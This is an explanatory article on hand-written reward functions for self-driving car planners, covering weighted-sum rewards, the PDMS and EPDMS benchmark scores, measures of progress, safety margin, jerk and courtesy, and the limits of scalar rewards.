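# Hand-Written Driving Rewards and Why They Differ from What People Want

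## What a driving reward is

A driving reward is a rule that gives a number to each moment of a drive, with higher numbers for better driving. Engineers use these rules to train the programs that plan a self-driving car's path and speed, to choose between possible paths while the car is on the road, and to compare one program with another. Most measure a few things, such as distance covered and closeness to a crash, multiply each by a weight, usually chosen by hand, and add up the results. The total can then be high for a drive that passengers, other drivers or the engineers themselves would call bad.

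A self-driving car is on a two-way street with one lane in each direction. A double-parked delivery van blocks its lane, and another car is approaching from the opposite direction. The self-driving car can pull out now and pass the van before the other car arrives, or it can stop and let the other car through first.

Four quantities bear on the choice. Progress, the distance covered along the route, favours going now. Safety margin, how close the car comes to a crash, favours waiting, since pulling out leaves the car facing oncoming traffic. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, is measured in metres per second cubed and stands in for discomfort. It can count against either plan, because swerving round the van and stopping late behind it both produce a lot of jerk. A courtesy term penalises the car for delaying others or making them brake, so it counts against going now if the oncoming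 driver has to slow down.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, simulated nearly this scene. Their car had to enter an oncoming driver's lane to get past an obstruction. When its cost function included only its own safety, speed, comfort and distance to the goal, the car went first and the other driver had to brake. When they added a courtesy term and changed nothing else about the car, it waited.

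### The weighted sum

The program that turns what the car perceives into a planned path and speed is the policy, or planner. The reward function is the rule that gives each moment its number. A common form, with the four quantities above, is

R = w₁ · progress + w₂ · margin − w₃ · jerk − w₄ · imposed delay

where the w's are fixed weights. Adding up R over a whole drive gives the return, and training tries to make the return as large as possible. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write it as G = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁): the reward at each step depends on the situation, the action the car takes and the situation that follows. A policy's overall score is its average return across the drives it would produce. Many training set-ups also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, so that a metre gained now counts for more than a metre gained in a minute.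 Engineers who work on motion planning and control mostly speak of cost, which is the same quantity with the sign reversed, and they try to make it small.

The weights set how much each term counts relative to the others. Suppose that going now gains 12 metres over waiting but delays the oncoming driver by 2 seconds, and that the plans are otherwise equal. With w₁ at 1 point per metre and w₄ at 4 points per second, going now scores 4 points more than waiting. If w₄ is raised to 7, going now scores 2 points less.

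*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a driving reward is usually a weighted sum. The terms in the reward vary much more. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts them into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, with no category for courtesy. Most of the publications it covers added the terms without weights to set priorities, and nine left out comfort.

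Engineers use such a sum in three ways. When it is a training reward, the policy drives, usually in simulation, and the training procedure adjusts the policy towards behaviour that raised the return. When it is a selection rule, no learning is needed. The planner generates candidate paths, scores each one and follows the path with the highest score. When it is a benchmark score, researchers use it to compare planners on the same scenes and publish the averages. A flaw in a training reward or a selection rule changes how the car drives, whereas a flaw in a benchmark score misranks planners that already exist.

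One formula has served as a selection rule, a benchmark score and a training reward. It began as the selection rule in PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that won a 2023 planning competition on nuPlan, a large public driving dataset with its own simulator. *NAVSIM* (2024) then turned it into a benchmark score, the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS). By September 2026, developers had trained several planners with PDMS as the reward, and *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared them.

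### PDMS and EPDMS

PDMS scores a four-second plan between 0 and 1:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

The two factors in front are gates, which cut the whole score when the car breaks a hard rule. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, give the pass marks:

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car causes no collision, ½ if it hits one static object such as a traffic cone, and 0 if it hits a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian.
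- DAC (drivable area compliance) drops to 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered as a share of what PDM-Closed could safely have covered, capped at 1.
- TTC (time to collision) is 1 if the car always stays more than 0.9 seconds from a collision, supposing that it held its speed and heading, and 0 otherwise.
- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration, jerk and a few related quantities stay within set limits, and 0 otherwise.

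The weighted terms can make up for one another, as *Driving on Registers* (2026) points out, so more progress can offset discomfort, but no amount of progress can offset a gate at zero. The weights of 5, 5 and 2 come from PDM-Closed and the 2023 competition. *NAVSIM* defends them by noting that the top three entries in its 2024 challenge kept their places under equal weights, though this is evidence about only those three entries.

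To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in the van example PDM-Closed could safely cover 20 metres in the four seconds. A plan that stops behind the van covers 6 metres, and a plan that passes it covers 18. Stopping then scores (5 × 0.3 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 12 = 0.71.

| Plan | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
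| Pass with room to spare | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Pass with under 0.9 s to a collision | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Pass and clip a traffic cone | ½ | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Pass and clip the van | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The order looks sensible, although PDMS has no courtesy term. Passing with room to spare scores 0.96 whether or not a real oncoming driver would have had to brake. The formula also applies to only one scene at a time. *S2Planner* (2026) warns that putting a planner's average NC, EP and other subscores into it does not give the planner's average PDMS.

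Across the whole dataset behind NAVSIM, recorded human drivers score 0.91 on average, and a dummy planner that just holds its speed and heading scores 0.79, because most driving is uneventful. The benchmark therefore keeps only harder scenes, where the human average is 0.95 and the dummy's is 0.22. The human average is this high partly because NAVSIM also excludes every scene in which the human driver scored below 0.8.

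The extended version, EPDMS, adds two gates and two weighted terms and splits the total by 16. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, define it in this way:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

DDC penalises driving against the direction of traffic and can be 0, ½ or 1. TLC is 0 if the car disobeys a traffic light. LK, lane keeping, fails if the car stays too far from the centre of its lane for too long. HC, history comfort, replaces C. EC, extended comfort, fails if acceleration or jerk differs too much between the plans the car makes at successive moments (*DriveVLA-M0*, 2026).

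These rules alone would penalize a car for passing a double-parked van, because it has to leave its lane and face oncoming traffic. Cao and colleagues therefore added a filter that removes the penalty if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule in the same scene. They give the example of a driver who briefly enters the opposite lane to get around an obstacle.

With the filter, which plan scores higher can depend on what the one recorded driver did. Suppose the roomy pass lowers DDC to ½ and LK to 0. Without the filter it scores ½ × (4.5 + 5 + 0 + 2 + 2) / 16 = 0.42, below the 0.78 for waiting. If the recorded driver also passed the van and broke both rules, the filter restores DDC and LK to 1 and the pass scores 0.97. If the recorded driver waited, the pass stays at 0.42. Published EPDMS figures may also come from different versions of the score, which matters when comparing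 them. *DriveFuture* (2026) separately reports scores computed before the filter fix reached the official leaderboard.

### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

PDMS comes from open-loop testing, which scores one plan against a recorded scene. The planner receives the scene once and produces a four-second driving plan that it cannot revise. A simulated controller then follows the plan while every other road user repeats its recorded motion. The oncoming car in the van scene would keep moving as recorded, even if the self-driving car were in its lane.

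In closed-loop testing, the car's actions change what it encounters next. If it drifts half a metre too far left, it has to plan its next move from there, so small errors can grow. This kind of testing is closer to real driving, but it is slow, and simulated camera images still differ from real ones.

Cao and colleagues tried to get some of the benefit with less computation. They rendered camera views in advance from a range of positions around the spot where the human driver ended up after four seconds. The planner plans again from each view, and these second-stage scores are averaged, with more weight on views close to where its first plan ended. The final score is this average multiplied by the first-stage score. Other vehicles do react to the car here, but the score still doesn't penalize the car for making them brake.

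Across 83 planners, the two-stage score accounted for about 80% of the variation in nuPlan's closed-loop scores, against 70% for a single stage. The comparison left out the traffic-light, lane-keeping and extended-comfort terms because nuPlan's closed-loop test does not support them. The nuPlan score also has much the same components as PDMS. The result is good evidence that a test needing less computation can stand in for one needing more, but it gives no evidence that people would like the driving.

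### Misspecification, and whose preferences count

Reward misspecification is a difference between how the reward ranks driving and how the people concerned would rank it. This fault is separate from any weakness in the planner. Knox and colleagues observe that even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the measure it optimises. More training improves a weak planner if the reward is good, but with a misspecified reward it makes even a skilled planner better at the wrong thing.

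The definition depends on who counts as "the people concerned", and driving concerns many people. Knox and colleagues list passengers, nearby pedestrians and cyclists, residents, manufacturers, taxi companies and regulators, and note that the weight each deserves may vary by region. Researchers who say that a planner matches "human preferences" can mean what drivers do, what passengers like, what raters judge better, or what other road users want.

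Data on what drivers do is the easiest to collect, because there are many recordings. Sun and colleagues used 153 lane changes filmed on a Californian motorway. They inferred a cost function that would explain the driving from 100 of them and tested it on the other 53. The function reproduced those 53 more closely when it included a courtesy term, which suggests that drivers give some weight to one another's convenience. They also cautioned that a model of how people drive might not be what anyone wants a car to optimise.

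Studies of passengers give one reason for that caution. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 students drive in a simulator and later ride through the same situations as passengers. They experienced four driving styles, one of which was their own, unlabelled. On average they preferred a more defensive style than the one they had driven. Most chose the style they believed to be theirs, but on each task between 46% and 67% of them failed to identify their own driving. The sample was small and young, and the simulator did not move, so participants could not feel jerk. In a later simulator experiment, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), only some participants liked a style that mirrored their own, and the majority similarly favoured a passive one.

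Raters judge driving from outside the car and may prefer a different path from the one the driver took. In *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025), an annotator compared pairs of paths through the same scene, one of them the human driver's, and chose the better one. In 503 test pairs where the human had made unusually little progress and the alternative was faster, the annotator chose the human's path 304 times and the alternative 199 times (40%). That figure doesn't estimate how often raters and drivers disagree in general, because the pairs came from deliberately ambiguous scenes and a single expert labelled them all.

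What other road users want is the hardest of the four to find out. Sun and colleagues gave the other driver a cost function, rather than asking any road users, and computed how much the self-driving car's behaviour raised that cost. The result depends on whose cost is used, because road users want different things. At the double-parked van, the oncoming driver would like the car to wait, while the driver stuck behind the car would like it to go. In one of their simulations, the self-driving car had a third car behind it and a heavy weight on courtesy to the oncoming driver alone. It backed up to block the third car until the oncoming driver had passed.

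## Measuring progress, safety margin, jerk and courtesy

Before choosing weights, an engineer must define each of the four terms as a number that a computer can calculate from the car's motion and surroundings. Each term has several common formulas, which mostly give similar results on an open road but differ in slow traffic, on streets lined with parked cars, and wherever two drivers want the same piece of road.

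### Progress

The simplest measure of progress is speed, or the distance covered since the last time step. It gives the planner feedback at every moment, but it rewards movement in any direction. In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues call this a major problem, because a car driving away from its destination still earns a reward. Using straight-line distance to the destination only partly solves this, since the right road may lead away from the destination at first. They recommend measuring distance along the route.

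Other designers set a target speed and penalise departures from it. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos, 2019) uses the penalty (v − v_d)², where v is the car's speed and v_d the desired speed. If v_d is 25 metres per second and the traffic is moving at 15, the car loses 100 points at every step, before weighting, even though it didn't cause the queue. The penalty doesn't affect the choice between plans that all incur it equally, but it makes any way out of the queue more attractive, including a tight squeeze into the next lane.

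Knox and colleagues examine a more careful candidate, the share of the route completed in each step:

progress = (route left before the step − route left after it) / length of the whole route

Progress measured this way adds up to 1 over a completed trip. A car can't earn anything by driving round the block, because each metre lost cancels a metre gained. The measure still fails in a simple case. Suppose one car takes every passenger exactly halfway and stops, while another cancels half its trips before setting off and completes the rest. Both average 0.5, but Knox and colleagues would rather use the service that cancels, and most passengers would presumably agree.

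The problem arises because the reward values every metre equally. If arriving were worth 0.8 and covering the distance only 0.2, the first car would average 0.1 and the second 0.5. Even then, the value of a drop-off point depends on the passenger. Stopping short of the chemist's matters more to someone collecting urgent medicine than to someone buying a snack, and the car seldom has that information. Knox and colleagues suggest that passengers could choose to provide it. Rewarding only arrival would avoid the halfway problem, but it would provide little feedback for training until a drive succeeds.

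Benchmarks usually measure the car's progress against a reference. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan benchmark, divides the car's progress by that of the human driver in the recording, and *ASSCG* (2026) still uses this ratio, capped at 1. The ratio accounts for traffic, since the human driver faced the same traffic, but it also makes one driver's pace the standard. In the van example, if the recorded driver waited, waiting and passing both score 1, although PDMS gave them progress scores of 0.3 and 0.9.

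*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets an even looser pass mark for progress. A car passes if it gets more than 1 metre further along its route and never strays more than 4 metres from it. A car that never sets off or takes a wrong turning would fail, but the test can't distinguish a brisk drive from a slow one.

### Safety margin

Many rewards measure safety only by a fixed penalty for collisions. A scrape in a car park then gets the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed, and a near miss gets none. Scaling the penalty by speed makes it smaller for the scrape, but the designer has to decide how steeply it rises. One formula in the 2024 review is −x(v² + 0.5), where v is speed and x is a constant. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) uses −(0.5 + 0.5·v/v_max), where v_max is the car's top speed. With speeds in metres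 per second and v_max at 15, the first formula penalises a crash at 15 about 50 times as heavily as a crash at 2, while the second penalises it less than twice as heavily.

Designers add a penalty for being close to things so that near misses count. For motorway driving, Makantasis and colleagues use e^−(δ − δ₀), where δ is the distance to another vehicle in the same lane and δ₀ is the minimum safe distance. Suppose δ₀ is 5 metres. A car creeping 2 metres behind another in a queue gets a penalty of 20, while one doing 30 metres per second only 10 metres behind another gets 0.007. The penalty is about 3,000 times larger in the harmless situation than in the dangerous one. The formula also treats any gap at or below δ₀ as a collision.

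Parked cars cause a similar error. A penalty based on distance to the nearest object of any kind accumulates along a street with cars parked on both sides. The planner can reduce it by stopping, which is no use, or by moving away from the nearer row, perhaps towards oncoming traffic. Makantasis and colleagues avoid this by counting only vehicles in the car's own lane, but then a car about to cut in from the next lane adds no penalty until it enters that lane.

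*Balancing Progress and Safety* makes the penalty depend on direction:

penalty = [((|dₓ| − cₓ)/rₓ)^Pₓ + ((|d_y| − c_y)/r_y)^P_y + 1]^−P

Here dₓ and d_y are the lengthwise and sideways distances, and the c's are the distances at which the two vehicles would touch. The r's are the clearances the designer wants, and the exponents set how much each direction counts. For a static obstacle, sideways clearance counts more. The researchers calculate the penalty once with fixed clearances and again with clearances that depend on speed and acceleration. Only the second version can use different clearances for a slow queue and a motorway. In simulated junctions without traffic lights, their full reward reduced collisions by an average of 21% compared with earlier rewards, though it also differed from them in several other ways.

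Time to collision accounts for motion more simply. For a car following another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. Headway is the gap divided by the following car's own speed. The scenes below use invented numbers.

| Scene | Gap | Own speed | Closing speed | Time to collision | Headway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creeping in a queue | 2 m | 1 m/s | 0.2 m/s | 10 s | 2 s |
| Approaching a stopped car | 20 m | 10 m/s | 10 m/s | 2 s | 2 s |
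| Tailgating on a motorway | 10 m | 30 m/s | 0 | never | 0.33 s |

Time to collision handles the queue correctly. The 2024 review rates it above headway and distance because a low value nearly always means that someone must act at once. A high value is less informative. The tailgater has no finite time to collision because the two speeds match, but it would have a third of a second to react if the car in front braked hard. A reward that uses time to collision therefore also needs headway or a similar measure.

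Time to collision also assumes that all road users keep moving in the direction they are facing. On a bend, a car parked at the outer kerb may be straight ahead, so the formula predicts a crash that any driver would avoid by following the road. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the measure as uninformative in slow scenes too. The pass mark is 0.95 seconds, close to the 0.9 in PDMS, so a plan with 1 second to spare scores the same as one with 10.

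None of these formulas records who bears the risk. For *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) asked a representative sample of people in Germany how a self-driving car should move through everyday traffic situations. Respondents' choices differed significantly from pure collision avoidance, and they would accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users. A margin term that records only the nearest gap can't express that preference, because it treats half a metre from a cyclist the same as half a metre from a lorry.

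### Jerk and comfort

In training, the comfort penalty is often the sum of squared jerk over the drive. Engineers also use the average or the maximum, as *Comparative Study of Cooperative Platoon Merging Control Based on Reinforcement Learning* does for a group of vehicles. Benchmarks tend to use a pass/fail threshold. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* limits lengthwise jerk to 4.13 metres per second cubed (m/s³) and also limits acceleration and turning. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) gives 4 m/s³ as a typical threshold.

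The two kinds of measure can rank the same drives in opposite orders. Suppose one car lurches back and forth at 4 m/s³ for ten seconds, and another drives smoothly except for a fifth of a second at 4.5. With a pass mark, the first passes and the second fails. Squared jerk, added up over time, is 160 for the first and about 4 for the second, which is much closer to how a passenger would judge them. Pass marks can also hide changes in jerk after training, because a planner may become much rougher and still pass.

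To find out what passengers feel, de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues put 23 people in a moving simulator with their eyes closed and had each of them rate 136 short movements (*Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, 2023). From the ratings, they estimated the peak accelerations at which a movement goes from "so-so" to "bad" and from "very bad" to "terrible". The table compares these estimates with the 2022 pass marks, in metres per second squared (m/s²).

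| Direction | Upper limit of "so-so" | "Terrible" above | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1.23 | 2.12 | 2.40 |
| Backward, roughly as in braking | 1.13 | 2.02 | 4.05 |
| Sideways | 0.98 | 1.87 | 4.89 |

The comparison is rough because the participants couldn't see the movements coming, which some said was itself uncomfortable. No movement went above 2 m/s², so two of the "terrible" figures lie slightly outside the tested range. Still, the sideways pass mark is more than two and a half times the "terrible" level, so a car could probably pass the comfort test while giving a ride that many passengers would hate.

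Oddly, people on average rated movements with higher jerk as slightly *less* uncomfortable. The effect was small, and while twelve of the 23 people showed it, six showed the reverse. The experiment's design probably explains this, since a movement with higher jerk and the same peak acceleration ends sooner. De Winkel and colleagues don't rule out that high jerk makes a ride worse. *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving* (Horn, Rossner and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found jerk mattered even more than acceleration.

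Proposed limits for jerk also vary widely. De Winkel and colleagues mention 2.94 m/s³ from a survey of public transport and 0.6 m/s³ from a Swedish rail study, and Horn and colleagues give 0.53 m/s³ as the smallest jerk that people notice. Some of the spread comes from how researchers smooth the data. The time step also affects the calculated jerk. If successive acceleration readings differ by 0.2 m/s², the jerk is 2 m/s³ with readings every tenth of a second and 0.2 m/s³ with readings every second. A jerk limit therefore means little unless the designer also states the time step and the smoothing.

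Even a perfect jerk measurement leaves out much of what passengers notice. Horn and colleagues drove 36 people round a test track with three styles of braking, and the passengers rated all three as comfortable. They seemed to prefer steady braking at a stop sign, but the style they most often chose as their overall favourite copied a chauffeur, who eased off the accelerator, let the car coast and then braked gently. Horn and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which passengers found braking that peaked at 0.81 m/s² less pleasant than braking that peaked at 1.35 m/s², partly because the gentler braking started too soon.

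Braking can also start too late. Knox and colleagues describe a passenger who is frightened because the driver hasn't braked yet and may not have seen the hazard, although the driver has seen it and stops safely. Suppose a car at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) has to stop 2 metres behind a queue. If it brakes at 1.4 m/s², it must start about 72 metres away. At 2.8 m/s² it can start at 37 metres, so the passenger spends another two and a half seconds approaching the queue at full speed. Both plans stay within the 2022 braking limit, and time to collision never drops below about 1.2 seconds in either, so the formulas treat the later stop as acceptable.

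Knox and colleagues consider asking passengers to rate their rides, but people report their own feelings unreliably, and a survey after every trip would annoy them. Whether someone uses the service again may be better evidence, but this is known only long after the ride and also depends on the fare and waiting time.

### Courtesy

To say that a car causes another driver delay or braking implies a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and Sun and colleagues build that comparison into their formula:

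courtesy cost = max(0, C_H − C_alt)

total cost = C_self + λ · courtesy cost

C_H is the other driver's cost under the car's plan, and C_alt is the lowest cost that driver could have had in some alternative situation. C_self is the car's own cost, and λ sets how much courtesy counts. The max penalizes the car for making the other driver worse off than in the alternative, but doesn't reward it for making them better off. Sun and colleagues base this asymmetry on evidence that people feel losses more strongly than gains. In their simulations of a lane change, raising λ made the car leave a larger gap, until the driver behind no longer had to brake.

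There are three alternatives: the car is not there, the car does everything it can to help, or the car carries on as it was. All three give the same answer in most of the scenes tested. The exception is a scene in which a human driver wants to turn right as the self-driving car approaches from the left. Suppose the human driver's cost is 5 if the car goes first and 2 if it yields, the car's own costs are 1 and 2, and λ is 1. The car chooses the option with the lower total.

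| Alternative | C_alt | Total if the car goes first | Total if it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car not there | 2 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Car fully helpful | 2 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Car carries on | 5 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 2 + 0 = 2 |

The car yields under the first two and goes first under the third, as it did in the simulation.

Sun and colleagues warn that penalizing the car for the other driver's whole cost, with no alternative subtracted, might make it too timid. Subtraction alone can't prevent that, because at any given moment it takes the same amount off every plan's cost. In the example, using the whole costs would give totals of 6 and 4, and the car would still yield. Only the floor at zero can change the decision, and only if some plan brings the other driver's cost below C_alt. No plan can do that when the alternative is a fully helpful car, but many can when the alternative is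 the car carrying on, and the car may then inconvenience the other driver a good deal without penalty.

Another weakness of using carrying on as the baseline is that the planner recalculates it at each step from what the car was just doing. Once the car has begun to push in, pushing in becomes the baseline, so finishing the maneuver incurs no penalty.

Other papers measure courtesy differently. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (2021) penalises the squared difference between the speed of the driver behind and the speed limit. This is easy to calculate, but it also penalises the car when the driver behind prefers to go slower than the limit. *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) rewards the car for keeping the range of things the other driver would probably do similar to what it would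 be without the car present. A change that helps the other driver can therefore lower the reward as much as one that hinders them.

Social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how people weigh their own rewards against someone else's, needs no baseline. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, write a driver's utility as

g = cos(φ) · r_self + sin(φ) · r_other

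where the r's are the rewards to the driver and to the other party. At φ = 0° the driver is egoistic and ignores the other. At 45° (prosocial) both count equally, at 90° (altruistic) only the other counts, and at −45° (competitive) the driver tries to come out ahead. To take invented numbers for the van scene, say going now is worth 10 to the self-driving car and 3 to the oncoming driver, while waiting is worth 6 and 8. An egoistic car goes and a prosocial one waits. The choice flips where 4·cos(φ) = 5·sin(φ), at about 39°.

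Schwarting and colleagues used the formula mainly to predict other drivers. They tried different angles and kept the one whose predicted path best matched what the driver did. On 92 motorway merges, this cut the squared error in predicted position by 25% compared with a model in which drivers don't respond to one another. Modelling drivers as interacting but purely egoistic cut it by only 5%. The estimated angle could change within seconds. In one merge, a driver refused to make room, then dropped back, then closed the gap again. The angle therefore seems to describe a driver's current behaviour better than their personality. Predicting drivers well doesn't settle which angle to give a self-driving car. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a prosocial one may be desirable, or that the car could become more competitive when merging.

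These rewards are a guess at what the other driver wants, like the cost function that Sun and colleagues gave that driver, though Schwarting and colleagues learn theirs from recorded driving. The rewards' scale also matters, because if a change of units doubles r_other, a car at 45° no longer gives the two people equal weight.

### Missing terms, double counting and rewarded methods

Leaving a term out of a reward is the same as giving it a weight of zero. If a reward includes progress and collisions but not the passenger's experience, it doesn't penalize harsh acceleration. Designers sometimes leave a term out because it is hard to define. Knox and colleagues tried to write one for obeying the law, based on the penalties for breaking it. Those penalties include fines, hours lost in court and possibly time in prison, and there is no obvious way to convert them to a common unit. They also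 don't account for the burden on other people, including the police, and the rules vary by region.

The opposite fault is to count one outcome twice. For example, a reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs penalises damage to the car twice. Dropping either term would leave something out, since collisions also hurt people and repair bills also reflect everyday wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision term into harm to people and animals, harm to property, and repairs, and then counting repairs once. Courtesy terms can also lead to double counting. Sun and colleagues' cost functions for the car and the other driver both include closeness to other vehicles, so one narrow gap can raise both the margin term and the courtesy term. This may be deliberate, since two people are in danger, but the designer should be aware of it when choosing λ.

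A third fault is to reward a method of driving well instead of the result. Published reward functions have included rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight, overtaking, and not changing lanes. These habits are often part of good driving, but each can also make driving worse. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In one racing simulation that Knox and colleagues cite, the cars were rewarded for keeping to the middle of the track, so they stayed there and missed the fastest line.

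Adding reward of this kind is called reward shaping. Training uses the true reward, for outcomes that matter, plus a shaping reward that hints at how to achieve them. The hints can speed up learning because outcomes such as arrival come late and rarely. Knox and colleagues found shaping in most of the published rewards they reviewed. They recommend writing the two parts separately so that anyone can check whether the hints have changed which driving scores best.

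Some forms of reward shaping are guaranteed not to change which behaviour is best. The best-known one gives each situation a score and rewards the car for the *change* in that score at each step, with a small correction if later rewards are discounted. If the car earns a bonus for every second it spends in the centre of the lane, it loses more reward the longer it takes to pass a double-parked van. If it instead loses a point when it leaves the centre and gains one when it returns, the two cancel out, and the shaping adds no penalty for passing the van.

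## What a weighted sum can and cannot express

Suppose an engineer can measure progress, safety margin, jerk and courtesy perfectly. The engineer still has to combine these measurements into one number. Using a weighted sum means making several assumptions about what people want from driving, which are easy to overlook and in some cases false.

### Fixed exchange rates

Any two weights set an exchange rate between their terms. If a reward gives 1 point for each second saved and subtracts 10,000 for a crash, saving 30 seconds makes up for an extra crash risk of 30 in 10,000, or 0.3%. A penalty of 1 million would cut that to 0.003%, but under any finite penalty, saved time still makes up for some crash risk.

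Trading safety against time is not a fault in itself, since all driving carries some risk. Knox and colleagues point out that trading one outcome people want against another can leave them better off overall. But a weighted sum with fixed weights makes the same trade everywhere. With these weights, saving 30 seconds offsets a 0.3% crash risk both outside a school as children leave and on an empty road at night, though most people would surely accept far less risk outside the school.

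The engineer could make the crash term depend on who might be hit. That would fix one trade-off, but others also vary with the situation. A jolt matters more to a passenger holding hot coffee, and a short delay matters more to an ambulance crew. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that the best weights may change with the context or the manoeuvre, and none of the papers they reviewed adapted its reward to the context.

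Another option is to let passengers choose the weights. Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, trained one planner that takes weights for comfort, speed, efficiency and aggressiveness as an input. They drew new weights at random for each training drive, so the planner learned to drive under many combinations. In simulated towns, its average speed rose with the weight on speed, and its average jerk fell with the weight on comfort. A separate core reward, which the passenger can't change, covers collisions and lane violations. The method suits people who want different exchange rates between these goals, but the rates stay the same near a school unless someone adjusts them.

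### The missed compromise

A weighted sum cannot produce some styles of driving, whatever the weights. Suppose a car can merge in three ways, each with a score for progress and a score for courtesy. Progress has weight w, and courtesy has weight 1 − w.

| Style | Progress | Courtesy | Total at w = 0.3 | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 10 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
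| Timid | 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Moderate | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The assertive style scores 10w and the timid one 10(1 − w). These scores add up to 10, so the larger is always at least 5. The moderate style always scores 4, so no value of w selects it. As an engineer raises w, the car switches directly from timid to assertive at w = 0.5.

The Pareto front is the set of options that no other option beats on one measure without losing on another. All three styles are on it. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule that no linear weighting favours options where the front curves inwards, as it does at the moderate style. A linear weighting can still select a compromise with higher scores. If the moderate style scored 6 on both measures, any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

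At the double-parked van, the weighted sum correctly gives the compromise a lower score, because a car that pulls halfway out and stops gets in everyone's way. But in a merge, people may well prefer the compromise, a car that eases into a gap, to one that barges in or one that waits for minutes.

If the car tosses a coin before each drive to choose between the assertive and timid styles, it averages 5 for progress and 5 for courtesy, which beats the moderate style's 4 and 4. A defender of the sum can therefore argue that the car doesn't need the moderate style. That is a good argument for something that accumulates, such as fuel use, because the owner cares about the total, but it fails for courtesy. Every drive is still assertive or timid, and a driver whom the car has just cut off gains nothing from its courtesy to someone else the next day. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations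 of Markovian Rewards*, give a similar case with a single reward, in which people might prefer a reliable 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, though the gamble averages 5.5.

Replacing the sum helps only if the new rule scores each drive before averaging. Suppose the rule ranks styles by the worse of their two scores. Applied to single drives, it gives each extreme style 0 and the moderate style 4, so the moderate style wins. Applied to averages, it gives the coin-tossing car 5, and the moderate style loses again. Another such rule adds the square roots of each drive's two scores. Each extreme drive then scores √10 + 0, about 3.2, and so does the coin-tossing car on average, while the moderate drive scores 2 + 2 = 4.

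### The expected-utility defence

The best argument for using a single number comes from expected-utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply it to rewards. The theory concerns preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a set of possible drives with a probability for each. It has four conditions:

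- Completeness: given any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B still does so if both carry the same chance of turning into C instead.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

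If a person's preferences meet all four conditions, we can assign each drive a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the prospect with the higher average utility. Anyone who thinks no single number could capture good driving therefore has to reject at least one of the conditions, which can be awkward.

Suppose a company wants the fastest trips possible while keeping the average risk of a serious crash below 2 per million trips. The back road has a risk of 1 per million. The main road saves five minutes but has a risk of 3, so the company chooses the back road. Now suppose the car sets off only if a coin lands heads. The average risks fall to 0.5 and 1.5, both under the limit, so the company chooses the main road. Neither road has changed, but the preference has reversed, which violates independence. A fleet could similarly offset dangerous trips with very safe ones.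 Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal to show that limits on averages don't fit the theory.

Strict priorities violate continuity instead. If any reduction in crash risk, however small, outranks any saving of time, then no gamble between a faster safe trip and a crash is exactly as good as a slower safe trip. Vamplew and colleagues count such orderings among the goals that one number can't represent. A defender of weighted sums can answer that hardly anyone holds such strict priorities, since people accept some risk of a crash just to drive to the cinema.

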